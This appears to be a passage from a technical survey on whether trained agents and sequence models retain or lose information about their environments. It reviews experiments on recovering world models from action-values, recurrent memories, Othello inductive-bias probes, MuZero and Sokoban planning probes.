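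In general, a stochastic environment may require as many goals as it has states. If each action can reach at most N cells and the researcher knows which ones, N − 1 goals are enough for almost all rewards. More policies or discount factors cannot generally replace more goals.

Letcher and colleagues tested these results in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They trained agents on different numbers of goals, recovered a transition model from each agent's values, and used that model to plan for two goals the agent had never seen.

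| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every move succeeds | 1 | no error in the recovered model |
| Wind deflects half of all moves sideways | 4 | within about 1% of the best return |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of the best return |

These numbers depend on design choices. In the first version, the researchers subtracted a random number from each cell's reward, so that the single goal gave every cell its own value. In the windy version, they built into the recovery method the rule that a move can lead only to a neighbouring cell or back to the same one. In the teleporting version, they tried 5, 10, 20 and 68 goals, so the smallest sufficient number of goals could be below 20.

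Given the policy and the rewards, the transition function and the action-values determine each other if there are enough goals, so the values are an invertible recoding of a world model. With one ordinary goal, the values may lose distinctions, but only ones that don't matter for that goal.

### Velocities that no goal rewards

Letcher and colleagues also trained agents to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Each of the four goals was to bring the fingertip to within 0.2 of a particular point, so the rewards depended only on position. The recovered model nevertheless predicted the joints' angles and velocities accurately, with a normalized squared error of 0.00012. The researchers used this model for planning and obtained nearly optimal policies for three new goals, one of which was to reach a given pair of joint velocities.

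The low prediction error alone would be weak evidence that the recovered model captured what the actions do. P-learning started from a model in which almost nothing moves, and such a model may be nearly right over one short time step. But nobody could use it to plan, so the success on new goals is better evidence.

The agents kept information about velocity. No goal rewarded velocity, but the best action for reaching a goal depended on it. An arm swinging towards its target may have to brake, while an arm in the same position swinging away has to reverse. The result therefore doesn't show that training preserves information that agents don't need for their goals.

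The same study compared Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, each trained ten times. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its recovered model was −0.98, so better agents almost always had more accurate models. Some of this correlation arises because an agent's performance and its recovered model both come from the same action-values. Larger networks may also improve both. A poor recovered model shows that the values don't fit the true dynamics well, but the activations could still contain information that the values don't reflect.

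In MountainCar, a simulated car has to gain speed to climb out of a valley. One agent was trained on four positions and another on four velocities. Their recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than either was to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can contain similar models. However, if two models make nearly the same mistakes, the cause may be the shared training setup or the recovery method. The recovered models' success in planning for new goals is therefore stronger evidence about what the two agents learned than the similarity between the models.

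### Hidden facts in memory

The agents in these experiments observed the full state, so they didn't need to remember it. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied agents that had to infer part of the state from their history. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate action-values. During training, they measured how many bits of information each network's memory contained about the belief state (the probabilities of the possible states).

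One environment was a T-shaped maze with a corridor 50 cells long. The agent's first observation showed whether a treasure lay up or down from the crossroads at the far end. Under the best policy, the agent visits 102 states equally often, so identifying its state takes log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best agents' memories contained about 6.5 bits of information about the state, so they were close to an invertible recoding of it. The agents may not have lost the remaining 0.2 bits, because the estimation method gives only a lower bound.

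An agent needs to remember only one bit to turn the correct way, provided it can recognize the crossroads when it arrives. The other five or so bits record how far along the corridor it is. The agent doesn't need that information to choose actions, but it does need it to estimate values. With a discount factor of 0.98, a treasure with a reward of 4 is worth about 3.3 from ten steps away and 1.8 from forty. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating values generally requires more information than acting well. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return, but this result applies to networks trained in this way and doesn't establish a minimum for every successful agent.

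In another environment, a mountain, the agent starts facing north, south, east or west but never observes which. It moves forward, backward, left or right relative to that direction and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude, so it must infer its heading from how its altitude changes. Returns rose sharply as the memory's information about the belief state increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. This is consistent with losing a tested distinction harming performance, but it isn't conclusive, because the measurement combines heading with position and doesn't show which of them the weaker agents lacked.

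Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and affected neither rewards nor the rest of the environment. The agent received noisy observations of these variables. As training progressed, its memory contained more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy.

This looks like a partial loss of untested distinctions, but a falling lower bound could also mean that the information had become harder to extract. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the memory still contained more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them. Training therefore shifted the memory towards the relevant variables without limiting it to them. The results give some support to both sides of the dispute about surplus information. Gwern expected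 training to eliminate it, and here it did decline, but slowly enough that much of it remained after the agent was acting optimally.

### Remembering which environment it is

In ForkWorld, the corridor where "up" and "down" are sometimes swapped, the best action depends on a hidden fact. In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, the agents with memory succeeded far more often than the agent without it.

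Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the memories contained information about the dynamics. They trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its activations and its action, and compared the decoder with a baseline that always guessed the most common next position.

| Agent | Error when guessing | Error when using the activations |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28% | 28% |
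| Window of recent positions and actions | 47% | 33% |
| Recurrent, receives positions | 46% | 17% |
| Recurrent, receives positions and actions | 48% | 28% |
| No memory, but receives the version | 50% | 0% |

*The errors from guessing differ because the agents behave differently at the fork.*

The agent without memory had lost a tested distinction. This follows without a probe, because its inputs at the fork are identical in both versions and its activations depend only on those inputs.

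The errors of the agents with memory are harder to interpret. Some are unavoidable, because memory can't help an agent predict where "up" will lead on its first visit to the fork. The decoder may also have missed information. For the recurrent agent that received both positions and actions, a simple probe identified the version perfectly on later visits, but the transition decoder still had an error of 28%. An agent that received only positions had a slightly worse probe score but a much better decoder score. The ranking of the agents depends on whether the researchers use the probe or the transition decoder.

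### Boards with the same legal moves

Networks trained to predict Othello moves may keep the whole board or only enough of it to determine which moves are legal. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this without probing activations. They retrained a move-predicting network on 100 game sequences randomly labelled 0 or 1, with the same label for any two sequences that led to the same board. They then recorded how the network labelled new sequences, and repeated the procedure with 100 sets of labels. If the network relied on the board, it should give two sequences matching labels every time they lead to the same board, but only about half the time when they lead to different boards.

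This *inductive bias probe* does not depend on how the researchers describe the board. The "mine and yours" and "black and white" descriptions agree on which boards are the same, apart from the side to move, so switching between them cannot make the network fail the way it made linear probes fail.

Vafa and colleagues scored how well each network distinguished different boards. A network scored 0 if it always gave them the same label and 1 if its labels depended entirely on the board. They scored boards with the same legal moves separately from boards with different legal moves.

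| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.52 | 0.80 |

All five networks treated boards more alike when the legal moves were the same. In a related experiment, the researchers retrained networks to output the entire board. The predicted boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards.

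None of the scores in the first column is zero, so these networks did not treat boards with the same legal moves as identical. A network that had merged such boards completely would have trouble later in the game. A simpler example is another of the study's environments, where an agent moves along a line of five cells. Cells 2, 3 and 4 all allow a move in either direction, but after one move left, a second is legal if the agent started in cell 4 and illegal if it started in cell 2. A recurrent network that kept only the list of legal moves could not tell these cases apart.

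The same applies to Othello, where two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves after the next disc is played. Every network's top prediction was legal in at least 99.2% of Othello positions. Four of the five networks, all except the transformer, store information about past moves in a fixed-size memory, so they must have kept many of the differences between boards that affect later moves.

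Another test suggests that the networks also kept information about colour, which isn't needed to determine legal moves. Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to predict whether a board had more black or more white discs. The transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network with no earlier training on Othello. The earlier training made the answer easier to learn, but the retraining could change the whole network, so this doesn't prove that the original activations contained the answer.

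The finding about legal moves therefore doesn't settle which distinctions the networks have lost. It shows which distinctions a network uses most readily when it has few examples, but a network can keep a distinction without using it. The random-label test also covered only the first ten moves of games, so it doesn't show how the networks treat later boards.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in physics. A transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but when they retrained it to predict gravitational force, its predictions did not follow Newton's law. Fitting a formula to its predictions for each of five groups of solar systems gave five different laws. The force depends on the planets' distances from the sun, which follow directly from the positions in the network's input, but the network did not use them correctly.

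### Models and plans that cover part of the board

MuZero is an agent that plans with a learned model and reached superhuman strength in several games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes its three functions. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden code, the second predicts the next code and the reward from the current code and an action, and the third predicts a policy and a value from each code. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that the code's only purpose is to predict rewards, policies and values. The code could therefore lose a background pattern that never affects a video game's score without making any of these predictions worse.

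To test whether tying the model more closely to the environment would help, that study also trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations in five environments, including Sokoban and a simplified Pac-Man. The model became more accurate, but the role of planning didn't fundamentally change. This suggests that the observation details the ordinary model had missed were mostly unnecessary for planning.

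*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined MuZero's internal states by reconstructing observations from them. The reconstructions became less accurate as the model simulated more moves ahead, and they were more accurate in Go and Gomoku than in Atari games. Planning corrected many of the errors. But the networks in this study were also trained on reconstruction, which rewards a model for keeping information it might otherwise discard. The results therefore show what MuZero can keep when its training requires it, but are weaker evidence of what an ordinary MuZero loses.

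A model trained only to predict values can also be unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model generalized poorly when it had to evaluate policies unlike those in its training. This affects MuZero less because its search favours actions that its policy already makes likely, and the model is more accurate for those actions. The model's representation may have lost distinctions that training did not test, but the poor generalization could equally come from an inaccurate transition rule applied to a representation that contains everything necessary.

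An agent without an explicit model may still represent its own future actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. They gave each square two labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. If the event would not happen again, the label was "never".

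Linear probes predicted these labels much better from the agent's activations than from the board itself, even though each probe read only the 32 activations for one square in a layer. To test whether the agent used the labels, the researchers took levels with a short path and a long one, then added the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short path and a movement direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of the same size. Similar changes made it push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

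The plan covers only the squares the agent will use. Walls, unused floor and boxes that have reached their final places can all receive the label "never", so two boards that differ only in an unused corner may have the same plan. The plan also omits some future moves. If the agent will cross a square first from the left and later from below, the label shows only "left" until the first crossing.

These gaps come from the labels that Bush and colleagues chose, so they don't show what the agent has lost. The plan code is a lossy description of the board, but the same activations may also contain the walls and the unused floor, which these probes didn't look for. The agent observes the entire board at every step, so it doesn't need to remember the squares its plan omits. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the agent plans successfully while walls appear and disappear, which it could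 not do if it relied on a stored plan alone.

### Which designs can show a loss

The most reliable experimental design compares two situations in which the system receives the same input but the right answers differ. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) uses this design to test models that predict the next screen of an Android phone from the current screen and an action. For example, a user may have copied one of two texts before reaching the same screen. If the next action is "paste", the result depends on the clipboard, which the screen doesn't show. The study contains 800 such pairs, involving files, clipboards, ordered lists and timers.

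A model given only the screen and the action has to make the same prediction for both members of a pair. If the two outcomes are equally likely and never coincide, the best prediction gives each a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. Improving the model cannot remove this loss, because its input lacks the fact that distinguishes the two members.

The study also separates two reasons for failure. For any extra information that a model receives,

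excess error = relevant information still missing + error in using what the model has,

where the excess is measured against the best possible prediction from the full history. When the researchers gave the models the whole history, the first term was zero, but the models still failed on many pairs. When they supplied the relevant hidden fact directly, most of the failures disappeared. The history had contained the fact all along, in a form that the models could not use well.

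These are phone simulators and not agents with learned memories, but the same reasoning applies to the other designs.

| Design | What a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Identical inputs, different right answers | The system lacks the information, whatever its network computes |
| Recovering dynamics from action-values | The values don't determine the dynamics, or the recovery method failed; the activations may contain more |
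| Probing a memory or estimating its information | This decoder did not find the information |
| Retraining on a few new labels | The network doesn't readily use the distinction, but may have kept it |
| Training a model to reconstruct observations | The modified model failed to keep the details; the original may differ |

By this standard, only the ForkWorld agent without memory has a proven loss, and it lacks the information because its designers never supplied it. The experiments give better evidence of what agents keep. Agents retained velocity in Reacher and position in the T-shaped maze without a direct reward for doing so, because they needed this information to estimate values. The clearest sign of an agent discarding something it had observed is the decline in Lambrechts and colleagues' networks of information about variables that didn't matter to any part of the task.

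The frozen-memory test could help show whether those networks had lost the irrelevant variables. If new outputs trained to report one of these variables did well on memories from early in training but failed on memories from the end, the case for a loss would be much stronger. If they succeeded on both, the falling estimates would have reflected a change in the form of the information.
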